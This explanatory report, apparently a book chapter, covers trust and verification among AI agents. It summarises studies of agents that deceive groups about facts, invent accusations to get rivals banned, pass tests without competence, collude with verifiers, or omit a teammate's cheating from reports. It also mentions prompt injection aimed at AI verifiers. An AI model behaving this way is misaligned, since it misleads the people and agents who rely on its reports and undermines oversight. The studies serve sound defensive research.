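Agents can also pool what they know in a discussion, where a false report reaches everybody at once. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five AI agents on 120 puzzles about an object that moves from place to place. In one puzzle, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and then back to the pantry. The agents Hannah and Lucas see the last move. Mason misses it, so he last saw the turnip in the bottle. No agent sees every move, but the four other than Hannah have enough information between them to find the turnip.

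The agents shared what they had seen, discussed it for three rounds and then voted. In the deceptive version, Hannah claimed that the turnip had later gone back to the bottle. Yan and colleagues ran both versions of every puzzle with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, and counted the votes of the four agents besides Hannah. When every agent was honest, at least three of the four chose the right place in 72.5% of runs. With one deceiver, this fell to 14.2%, while the share of runs with a majority for the deceiver's location rose from 4.4% to 43.3%. Most of the other groups reached no conclusion. Of the three models, Grok-4.5 did best when every agent was honest and worst when there was a deceiver.

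The agents were less gullible than the fall to 14.2% suggests. They knew that at most one participant might be unreliable. If that was Hannah, the turnip was in the pantry, but if it was Lucas, the turnip was in the bottle. Yan and colleagues designed the deceptive version so that both explanations fitted the evidence, so a careful group should have answered "unknown". The groups that settled on the deceiver's location concluded more than the evidence supported.

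The true account was available throughout, and the three agents other than Hannah and Lucas mentioned it about as often as the false one. But in the last round, 71% of their statements supported the location the deceiver gave, and 25% supported the true one. Some agents, like Mason, had last seen the object where the deceiver said it was, which made the lie easier to believe.

In another test with GPT-5.5, the deceiver gave its false account and left before the discussion. The remaining four agents found the truth in about 31% of the puzzles, compared with 78% when the departing agent had said nothing useful. The false account did nearly as much damage as when the deceiver stayed to argue. Across the 120 puzzles, 273 honest agents were still citing it in the last round, and 197 supported its conclusion.

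The test shows that removing a liar isn't enough. If the haulage firm blocks an agent for inventing a closure, it also has to find and withdraw the reports that other agents based on the false claim. The test doesn't show that honest retelling alone would have kept the lie in circulation, because the agents could still read the original false account on a shared board.

Yan and colleagues also added three observers with no evidence of their own. When the observers read the finished discussion and voted separately, a majority of them chose the deceiver's location in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants. They found the truth about as often as the participants did, in 32 runs compared with 31. Having the observers join the discussion made the group more cautious. Wrong majorities fell by 90%, but right ones also became less common.

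### When nobody is lying

A group of agents can reach a wrong answer even when no member is trying to deceive the others, if one has read something false. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three agents questions about facts, common sense and morality, and gave some of the agents misleading passages. All the agents were trying to answer correctly. An agent working alone lost 12 to 43 percentage points of accuracy when it read a relevant false passage.

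Becker and colleagues compared a debate among three agents with a vote among three agents that answered separately, with the same number of misled agents in each. When one agent was misled, debate was no better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. Debate gave the misled agent a chance to persuade the two well-informed agents, which could otherwise outvote it. When two or three agents were misled, debate was often better, by up to 24 points, because the agents sometimes talked one another out of the error.

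The misled agents won over more agents because they disagreed with the others more often, not because they were unusually persuasive. When another agent disagreed with a misled agent, it was no more likely to switch to that agent's answer than to any other dissenter's.

A one-sentence warning that the information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when the agents voted after the debate, with no significant loss when the information was true. For the debates, Becker and colleagues selected passages that two AI judges had confirmed as misleading, so a typical false web page may do less harm. The haulage firm could still reasonably have each agent record its own answer before the agents discuss the question, and add the warning to their instructions.

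### Carrying the evidence with the claim

The copying and financial-report experiments give opposite impressions of AI chains because their agents had different jobs. Zeng's agents reissued every fact, while Singh and Pawar's replaced figures with calculations and calculations with prose. The haulage firm needs some summarizing because a dispatcher can't read every sensor log. But agents can send the original evidence with the summary so that the recipient can compare the two.

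In the bridge example, the firm's agent would attach the witness's signed words and the report's provenance to its message. If an agent changed "one lane closed" to "bridge closed", the dispatcher could see the difference.

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through five agents, either as plain text or with a record of each claim's source, evidence and history, and of whether the evidence supported it. With plain text, 63% of the claims kept their meaning when all five agents used the same model, and 31% when each used a different one. With the record, both figures were about 96% or 97%.

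Some of that improvement may have come from the format, because the agents with the record had to return the claim in a separate field while the others wrote a summary. Cao and Dou measured whether the claims stayed the same, not whether they were true. One model returned the complete record only 65% of the time, so having ordinary software attach the evidence would be safer than asking each model to copy it.

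Originals matter even more when agents are still working something out. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had AI agents play 56 small games whose rules they had to discover. In each chain, eight agents played one round each and left the next agent a note of up to 300 characters. After eight rounds, the chain had learned only about as much as a single agent with a full memory learned in four or fewer.

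Much of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Agents left out observations that meant nothing to them, so later agents could not combine those observations with others. Liu then let the writers see the full record of earlier rounds. With notes of the same length, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 70% of the loss and GPT-6 Astra recovered 82%, measured on the ten games where each had lost most. A weaker model recovered 40%. Telling the writers to record their evidence or keep a list of open questions helped little. An agent that updates the dispatcher through the morning should therefore write each summary from the original reports, not from its last summary.

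Restoring the original wording also worked in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. When they put the full description of the missing approval back into messages that had weakened the requirement, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the last agent to check its authorisation cut the rate to 1.6%, but left the requirement weakened for anyone who received the message later.

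A citation isn't enough if the agent never opened the source. An agent may read a claim in an article and cite the book the article mentions. A small pilot in *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) compared 28 citations with excerpts from the sources they credited. Eight excerpts fully supported the claim, eight partly supported it, and twelve didn't support it. The paper proposes recording who actually supplied each claim, whether the agent retrieved the credited source, and how many hops lay between them. This would also help the dispatcher avoid counting one witness twice.

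Evidence can expose a mistake only if someone reads it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 44 runs in which a verifier had wrongly approved an agent's work. The original mistakes included invented facts and garbled handovers, and the evidence needed to expose them was often available but unread. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) cites studies in which models, even when given the relevant documents, often made statements that the documents didn't support.

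When a report turns out to be wrong, the attached evidence helps identify who should lose standing. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a way to do this for AI research reports. A program starts from the faulty sentence and tests whether the agent that wrote it stayed faithful to what it had received. If it didn't, that agent made the error. If it did, the program follows the citation back to the agent that supplied the passage and repeats the test, until it finds an error or reaches an original document. For the bridge report, the search might end at the witness's own signed statement. If she stated there that the bridge is closed, the agents relayed her faithfully, and either she made a mistake or somebody put out false barriers.

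## Layered checks: when to verify, and how thoroughly

The haulage firm can't thoroughly check the evidence behind every report, because a call to the road authority takes minutes and a site visit takes hours. Layered checks therefore come in tiers that differ in speed and thoroughness.

### From a format check to an expert

The quickest tier checks format and signatures. Ordinary software can reject a report in a fraction of a second if it has no location, a date in the future or a signature that doesn't match. This stops forged and garbled messages, but not a well-formed lie with a genuine signature.

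An automated lookup or test compares the claim with something outside the message. A program could search the road authority's list for a reported closure, or run a set of tests on a piece of software. Lookups miss anything that isn't on the list, such as a closure that began ten minutes ago. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) warn in *AgentReputation* that agents can also learn to pass a familiar test without being competent, and recommend generating new tests as needed.

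An AI reviewer can check material that has no fixed format. It might detect that the report mentions a full closure while the photograph shows one lane open. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) identifies two typical mistakes. One is accepting partial evidence as complete, such as treating a "roadworks ahead" sign as proof of a closure. The other is inventing requirements, such as rejecting a good photograph because it doesn't show a street name. A dishonest agent can also mislead the reviewer with a prompt injection.

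Calculations allow a stricter check. If a routing service says that the fastest detour takes 42 minutes, the firm can run the same program on the same data and compare the results, which takes about as much computing as the original calculation. The service could instead attach a cryptographic proof that this program produced this answer from this data. The proof is quick to check and can keep the data private, but producing it takes extra time and computing power. Neither method catches bad data. If the map shows the bridge in the wrong place, the second run will repeat the mistake and the proof will still be valid. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about shared ledgers, which can preserve a record but can't establish whether the information in it is true.

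An expert can notice problems that nobody thought to test for. A bridge engineer might see that the bridge is open but unsafe for a loaded lorry. But experts are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong, and they disagree with one another.

A check is worth making only if its result could change the decision. In the bridge example, a detour adds 20 minutes to each lorry's trip and meeting the barriers adds an hour. If the chance of a closure is 50%, the dispatcher's best choice without a check is to reroute every lorry, which adds 20 minutes to each trip. With a reliable camera check, the lorries detour only when the bridge is closed, so the average delay falls to 10 minutes, a saving of 10 minutes per lorry. At a 99% chance of closure, the check would save only 12 seconds. The saving peaks at about 13 minutes when the chance is one in three, because rerouting and driving to the bridge unchecked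 then add the same average delay.

### Combining two checks

Suppose a lookup catches 80% of false reports, an AI reviewer catches 90%, and their misses are independent. If the firm runs both on every report and rejects anything that either one flags, a false report gets through only when both miss it. The share caught is:

1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 98%

The firm could save money by sending the reviewer only the reports that the lookup flagged, and rejecting those that the reviewer flags too. Now both have to catch a false report:

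0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

This is worse than either check alone, because the reviewer never sees the false reports that the lookup missed, and wrongly clears a tenth of those the lookup caught.

The 72% arrangement has advantages that these figures leave out. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 reports are false, and that the lookup wrongly flags 10% of true reports and the reviewer wrongly flags 5%:

| What the reviewer sees | False reports rejected | True reports rejected | Reviews needed |
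|---|---|---|---|
| Every report | 98 | about 131 | 1,000 |
| Only reports the lookup passed | 98 | about 131 | 830 |
| Only reports the lookup flagged | 72 | about 5 | 170 |

The last arrangement is the best of the three for closure reports. Accepting a false report sends each lorry on a needless 20-minute detour, while rejecting a true one delays it by 40 minutes more than the detour would have. Over the 1,000 reports, the mistakes add up to about 740 minutes per lorry under the last arrangement and 5,260 under the other two. If the reports were requests for payments that nobody could reverse, the firm would probably prefer to catch 98% and accept the false alarms.

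A firm that reviews only flagged reports should still send the reviewer a random sample of the others. Otherwise it won't learn how many false reports the lookup misses.

### Shared blind spots

The 98% figure depends on the two checks missing different errors. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no relation, the chance that both miss the same error is:

0.2 × 0.1 + ρ × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.02 + 0.12ρ

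Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations by asking AI judges which of two answers was better. Among ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, the average correlation was 0.21. At that level, the two checks would catch 95.5% of false reports. Among three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the average was 0.56, and the two checks would catch 91.3%. The AI reviewer catches 90% alone, so the lookup would add only 1.3 percentage points. Correlations on road reports could be different, but these results show that a high correlation can remove most of the benefit of a second check.

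Hossain and colleagues also calculate how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Their ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/ρ, or about five. Near-copies add even less. When Hossain and colleagues trained the same model twice, changing only the random starting point, the second version added the equivalent of 0.11 independent judges.

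Buying models from several developers may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from one developer. But Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different developers were about as correlated as those of three Google models. Leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open models (0.07), and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, to 3.8. But the small models made many more errors, and on the same test the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

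Models can share a convention as well as a gap in knowledge. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry question for which four models all gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole. The expected answer was the same quantity expressed in kilojoules per gram.

AI judges can share blind spots even when few of their errors overlap. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. But if two judges each erred independently on 20% of items, both would be wrong on only 11% of the items that either got wrong. An overlap of 16% can therefore still be more than chance would produce.

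The choice of second reviewer can matter. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, didn't do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

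A popular way to save money is to have a cheap judge decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to an expensive one. Shared errors also limit how much accuracy this can add. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested it with two cheap models that give probabilities but no explanations. When one of them, Jev, was confidently wrong, 96% of the larger models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. Combining cheap and larger models was never more than 2.7 percentage points more accurate than using the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds. It could still save a lot of money, since the larger models cost 16 to 357 times as much to run. The haulage firm would gain more accuracy from a camera than from a second AI model reading the same message.

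### How often to audit

Checks can also deter cheating, and for this the firm doesn't need to check everything. Suppose a drone operator gains G by sending an old photograph instead of flying to the bridge. If the firm catches the operator, the operator forfeits G and pays a penalty L. The chance of this, p, is the share of jobs the firm audits multiplied by the chance that an audit detects a fake. On average, cheating brings the operator:

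(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is zero or less when p is at least G / (G + L). With a gain of £100 and a penalty of £900, p has to be at least 0.1. If an audit detects 80% of fakes, the firm must audit 12.5% of jobs (0.1 / 0.8).

The required audit rate depends heavily on the penalty. If the firm could collect only £100, it would have to audit 62.5% of jobs. If audits detected only 8% of fakes, even auditing every job wouldn't be enough. Some cheats also keep their gain after being caught, such as a rival haulier whose false report has already delayed the firm's lorries. In that case p has to be at least G / L, and the audit rate rises to 13.9%.

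The firm has to audit jobs at random, because an operator that can predict the audits will cheat on the other jobs. Deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes, so the firm may need to audit a larger share of jobs to find them.

### Letting risk and reputation set the tier

A record of past checks can help the firm choose the next one. Chishti and colleagues propose AgentReputation, a framework for markets where AI agents fix and audit software. Each agent has a separate record for each type of task, and each entry includes the task, the result and the kind of check used. The framework ranks checks by how much they reveal and how hard they are to fool. Inspecting code without running it ranks below automated tests, which rank below review by an expert who tries to break the code.

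AgentReputation gives the example of a client who needs a security audit of a program that controls $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but its ten security audits had only automated checks. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and experts reviewed the audits and judged 85% successful. The first agent would probably rank higher on a single score. The system instead ignores the debugging, gives more weight to the expert reviews and chooses the second agent. It could still consider the first if that agent put up a larger deposit.

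Nobody has yet tested the AgentReputation proposal in an experiment. It gives stronger checks more weight, but ranking checks by strength doesn't show how many automated tests equal one expert review. Chishti and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also warn that an agent and its verifier could agree to approve bad work, and suggest assigning verifiers at random.

Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which an agent gains freedom as it gains trust. A newcomer might have a limit on the value of its transactions and need approval for each one, while an agent with a strong reputation works with little intervention. The system withdraws an agent's permissions if its score suddenly drops. Tomašev and colleagues would also make checks depend on whether an action can be undone. For example, the dispatcher can call lorries back from a detour, but may not be able to restore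 a day of cancelled deliveries.

A good reputation can justify checking routine jobs less often, but not skipping the check on an unusually valuable one. If the drone operator would lose £900 of future business as well as the £900 penalty, L rises to £1,800, and the audit formula requires the firm to check only 6.6% of jobs. But if one job offered a gain of £10,000 from cheating, the formula would give an audit rate of 106%, so even the certainty of an audit wouldn't deter the operator.

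Price competition, like a good record, can lead to fewer checks, because an agent that skips them can charge less. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend safety floors, checks that nobody may skip for certain tasks, such as payments or handling health data. They also worry that only wealthy users will be able to afford thorough checks, and want a minimum level of reliability for everyone.

### Bonds, challenges and panels

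A penalty deters only an agent that can pay it, so under the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues propose, an agent deposits a bond before starting work. A program holds both the bond and the client's payment. When the agent delivers, the program treats the work as good unless the client challenges it within a set period, which requires the client to deposit a matching bond. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the program then releases or confiscates the agent's bond.

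Most work then needs no panel, and the challenger's bond discourages baseless complaints. If the winner takes the loser's bond, a challenge pays on average only when the challenger is more than 50% likely to win. But a client with little money may be unable to afford the bond, even to challenge an obvious fake. A panel of similar AI models could also share the blind spot that let the fake through.

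The scheme relies on someone checking the work in time. If the firm doesn't open the drone operator's photograph until the challenge period has ended, the operator gets its bond back, though Tomašev and colleagues would still lower the agent's reputation if an error is found later. The process is also too slow to protect the first recipient of an urgent report. The lorries will have taken the detour long before a panel rules on the closure, so the bond can only compensate the firm and discourage future false reports.

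### What human reviewers miss

Many systems make a person the last check, but people can review only so much. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once there is consistently more material than reviewers can handle, which can happen quickly when anyone can submit AI-written work. It cites two signs of strain in computer science. An estimated 21% of reviews at one 2026 conference were entirely AI-generated. At two 2025 conferences, about one in twenty accepted papers contained at least two references that were probably invented, and reviewers had let them through.

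Repetition makes people less careful. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users to approve individual commands by default, and they approved 97% of them. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous one (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

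Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Still, the results show that a person can add little to a good automated check. The automated check missed 116 commands. People would have caught about 16 of those if their misses had been independent of the software's, but they caught 6. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

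People also defer to machines, even in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were wrong much more often than a good AI system's would be, so the experiment doesn't show how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in hospitals.

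Training people to use AI may not stop them from deferring to its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors trained to use AI could choose whether to consult its advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, those whose advice contained errors scored 14 percentage points lower than the control group, which scored 84.9%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check, and that adding explanations doesn't reliably help. A link to the camera would help the dispatcher more than a paragraph explaining the AI's conclusion that the bridge is closed.

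Asking people fewer, more important questions seems to help. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting routine decisions through and requiring the person to give a reason when the system is uncertain. The dispatcher could also look at the camera before reading the AI's verdict.

### Web certificates and the 1.1.1.1 case

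Billions of people rely on the certificates that identify websites, which go through several tiers of checks. Before signing a certificate, an issuer is supposed to check that the applicant controls the web address. Browser and operating-system makers keep lists of the issuers they trust, known as root stores. One bad issuer can endanger everyone whose software trusts it. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates.

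That attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs run by several independent organisations. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed proof that at least two logs have recorded it. The logs make certificates visible without checking whether they are legitimate. Website owners can then use monitors, services that watch the logs and send an alert when a certificate for their address appears.

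These checks failed for 1.1.1.1, an address that millions of devices use to reach a service run by the internet company Cloudflare, which translates website names into numerical addresses. The failure became public in September 2025. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that Fina, a Croatian issuer, issued twelve certificates for the address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. An attacker who had one of these certificates and its private key, and who could intercept the traffic, could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina. Microsoft's root store included Fina, but those of Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla didn't. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

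Fina's staff had made the certificates to test their own system and had entered 1.1.1.1 by mistake. In Fina's report on the incident, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic explains that Fina's written procedures had allowed such test certificates since 2019. Fina also issued certificates without linting, an automated check of whether a certificate follows the technical rules. Linting might have flagged some of the certificates for other faults, such as the incomplete web address "test6", but it couldn't have shown who controlled 1.1.1.1. Fina's regular internal audits focused on customers' certificates and didn't examine its own tests closely enough.

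The logs recorded the certificates partly by luck. Most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't require proof of logging, so the certificates would have worked even if Fina hadn't logged them.

Cloudflare runs both a log and a monitor but still missed them, and it admits to three failures. Its monitor didn't send alerts for numerical addresses. Cloudflare also received too many legitimate certificates to review by hand and hadn't filtered them well enough. Because there were so many, it had left alerts off for some of its own addresses.

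Outsiders noticed the certificates in early September 2025. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports, on 2 and 3 September, and responded only after Youfu Zhang posted a public report listing three certificates still in force (Zhang, 2025, *Incident Report*). Cloudflare began investigating about half an hour later. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and by the next morning Fina had revoked them all, including one that had been valid for more than three months.

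Other participants in the discussion then searched the public records and quickly found more Fina certificates, including one for 2.2.2.2, which belongs to Oracle, and others for private network addresses and for names containing spaces. Fina added linting in December 2025, and an outside auditor delivered its report in February 2026.

Several of the checks failed because a test certificate for a numerical address was unusual. Fina's auditors weren't looking for one, and Cloudflare's monitor didn't send an alert about it. The evidence was public for a year and a half before anyone acted on it. Similarly, a public log of signed road reports would let the road authority find closures it never ordered, including the one the rival haulier invented, but only if somebody had set up a search and read the results.

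## Letting reputation decide which accusations are checked

The Fina certificates became known because outsiders noticed them and complained. A road-report network could also invite its members to accuse agents that break the rules, which takes less work than auditing everybody. But the rival haulier could accuse the witness's assistant of inventing closures. If the network believed the accusation and banned the assistant, the haulier would have silenced an honest source without sending a false road report.

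The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) calls this attack bad-mouthing or slandering. It also describes the on-off attack, in which an agent behaves well most of the time to build trust but occasionally misbehaves. *DGTEN* (2025) simulates a mix of the two, in which dishonest raters slander reliable agents in one period and stop in the next. An accuser can also mix true accusations with false ones to keep a good reputation.

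In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), Ye and Steinhardt studied how AI agents use a system for accusing one another and tested whether a record of each agent's past accusations could protect accused agents.

### Three simulated competitions

Ye and Steinhardt built three simulations. In the marketing simulation, each agent writes a post advertising a product, and 64 simulated users, played by an AI model, each pick a favourite or abstain. In the chatbot simulation, two agents answer the same request and five simulated users vote for the better answer. In the fishing simulation, the agents share a lake of 3,000 fish and can each take up to 100 per round. The fish breed, but if the agents take too many, the fishery collapses and the agents earn nothing from then on.

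Each simulation had written rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. In every round, an agent could accuse any number of others and give its reasons. Agents saw who had been banned, but not who had accused whom. A simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt ran each one eight times with different random seeds.

Half of the agents were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a model, or training it further, on examples of bad advice and insecure code that had nothing to do with competitors or accusations. They made other bad agents by giving them written instructions, in three versions. In one, they told the agent to win at all costs. In another, they also hinted that it could use the enforcement system to get rid of rivals. In the most explicit version, they told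 it to accuse rivals and invent convincing reasons.

### Accusing the competition

The simplest mechanism, Naive, bans every agent that anyone accuses. The fine-tuned agents soon used it against their rivals. One marketing agent planned to accuse another because their products competed directly. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the network removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Naive worked better in the fishing simulation, where most of the bad agents' accusations were true.

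The results were similar when Ye and Steinhardt used a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. The rate of false accusations didn't clearly change with the number of competitors. But when Ye and Steinhardt doubled the amount of bad training from 10,000 to 20,000 examples, bad agents made more false accusations and good agents made more true ones.

In early trials the chatbot agents rarely accused anyone, so Ye and Steinhardt told all of them to think about how to improve their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a rule. Pairing these instructions may have encouraged some agents to make accusations to gain an advantage, which is a weakness of the chatbot result. But the marketing agents also misused accusations, and they received no such prompt.

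### Checking the accusation, then the accuser

The next mechanism, Checked, adds a verifier. A very small AI model reads the accuser's reason and what the accused agent did in the last three rounds, and the network bans the accused only if the model finds a clear violation. This stops many false accusations, but the network has to run a check on every accusation. An accuser also faces no penalty for lying, so it can try again in the next round.

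Under Backfire, the network bans any agent whose accusation the verifier rejects. This discourages floods of false accusations, but it treats an honest mistake as harshly as a campaign of lies. It also bans agents whose true accusations the verifier wrongly rejects.

RepVote instead gives each agent a reputation as an accuser. It uses the beta formula, starting with two imaginary true accusations and one imaginary false one. If v is the number of accusations that the verifier upheld and f is the number it rejected, the score is:

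RepVote score = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a reputation score of 2/3. Each accusation adds the accuser's score to a running total for the accused, and the verifier checks the accusations only when that total reaches 2/3. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone, while an agent with a history of false accusations needs support from others or has to accuse repeatedly. After the check, the network updates the score of every agent that contributed and resets the total to zero.

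An agent can get around RepVote by mixing true and false accusations. If it makes two true accusations for every false one, its score never ends up below 2/3, however many lies it tells. True accusations are easy to find in a network with plenty of rule-breakers.

EscRepVote closes this gap by making each false accusation more expensive than the last. The first counts as three, the second as six, the third as nine, and so on:

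EscRepVote score = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Suppose the rival haulier has made two true accusations and two false ones:

RepVote: (2 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 2) = 4/7 = 0.57

EscRepVote: (2 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 3 × (1 + 2)) = 4/14 = 0.29

At 0.57, it takes two such accusations to trigger a check. At 0.29, it takes three.

A fixed penalty, with every false accusation counting as three, would be simpler. But an agent could still offset each lie with the same number of true accusations. The table shows how many true accusations an agent needs to keep its score at 2/3:

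| False accusations | True ones needed under RepVote | With a fixed triple penalty | Under EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

An agent that makes 300 accusations could therefore include 100 false ones under RepVote, 42 under the fixed penalty and only nine under EscRepVote.

The growing penalty also lowers the scores of honest agents that stay long enough. Suppose the verifier rejects 5% of a careful agent's accusations. The agent's score would be 0.68 after 100 accusations, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000, even though it is no less careful. This hardly matters in a simulation of 15 rounds, but a permanent network would need to give old mistakes less weight over time, as Cairn does with ratings, even though this also helps liars who are willing to wait.

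Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse*, covers people who frequently send online platforms manifestly unfounded complaints. A platform must first warn them, then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. Under the same Act, according to *Understanding the Emerging Role of Trusted Flaggers* (2026), national regulators can grant organisations a special status for reporting illegal content in their area of expertise, and can suspend or revoke it if their notices are inaccurate.

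### How the five mechanisms compared

Ye and Steinhardt tested each mechanism in 12 conditions, one for each combination of simulation and type of bad agent. After every round, they compared the share of rule-breakers that the network had removed with the share of rule-abiding agents it had removed, and they condensed the comparison into one number. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher is better. These are five of the mechanisms' results in four of the conditions:

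| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, told to accuse rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 conditions, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire came first in five conditions, all with bad agents whose instructions hinted at or demanded false accusations. Agents that lie constantly soon get themselves banned under Backfire. But Backfire also had the worst result of any mechanism, 0.72 with the fine-tuned chatbots, which is worse than banning agents at random.

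Backfire does badly when more of the rejected accusations are honest mistakes. In the marketing simulation with agents told to win at all costs, Backfire and EscRepVote removed about the same share of rule-breakers by the end, but Backfire removed roughly twice the share of rule-abiding agents. EscRepVote never bans an agent for making a false accusation and only reduces its influence. The network removes the agent if someone else's accusation against it holds up. This can be slower, but EscRepVote would be safer when the kind of attacker is not known in advance.

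Small differences between the scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt tested different penalties, they ran EscRepVote four more times on the fine-tuned marketing agents with its usual settings, and it scored 3.40 instead of the earlier 2.76. Chance could easily explain why Checked beat EscRepVote by 3.38 to 3.25 the one time EscRepVote finished third. A penalty of three did best in six of nine conditions, but five or seven did best in the other three conditions, so the choice of three is also uncertain.

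Reputation saved little checking on average. EscRepVote's verifier processed up to 37% less text than Checked's in eight conditions and up to 71% more in the other four. Averaged over all 12, the two processed almost the same amount, so the argument for EscRepVote rests on its accuracy. The amount of text processed can also be misleading, because a mechanism that quickly bans most of the agents leaves few to make accusations and can look efficient as a result.

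### What the simulations leave out

An AI model, GPT-5 mini, decided which agents counted as rule-breakers. Ye and Steinhardt found that it agreed with a stronger model on 81% to 89% of agents, but missed about a fifth to a quarter of those the stronger model considered rule-breakers. Some of the bans that counted as mistakes may therefore have been deserved. GPT-5 mini could also read the agents' reasoning, while the verifier saw only their actions, so an agent could count as a rule-breaker for something the verifier couldn't see.

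Each agent was also either good or bad, but the rival haulier could be truthful about every company except the one it competes with. Under EscRepVote, it could make six true accusations, then a false one against the haulage firm's best source, and still have the score of a newcomer. Only the verifier could then prevent that source from being banned.

Nobody attacked the verifier in these simulations, although it would be an easy target. It had only 0.6 billion parameters, because Ye and Steinhardt wanted one cheap enough to use at scale. It also reads the reason the accuser wrote, so a dishonest accuser could hide a prompt injection there. A network could guard against this by giving the verifier the accused agent's actions and a reason chosen from a fixed list, but the verifier would lose details that might help it.

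All five mechanisms depend on agents reporting violations. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put agents in teams where a scripted teammate could announce that it had cheated on a coding task. Claude models mentioned the cheating in about 87% to 97% of their final reports, while models from other developers did so in at most 20%. The agents had no instruction to report one another, whereas Ye and Steinhardt told theirs that reporting violations was everyone's responsibility. Without such an instruction, agents might report very few violations, and random audits would still be necessary.

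### Other ways to weigh complaints and records

An agent's reputation usually determines how strictly its own work is checked, as in Chishti and colleagues' framework. EscRepVote instead uses an agent's record to decide whether to check its accusations against others. Both uses assume that someone can do the checking.

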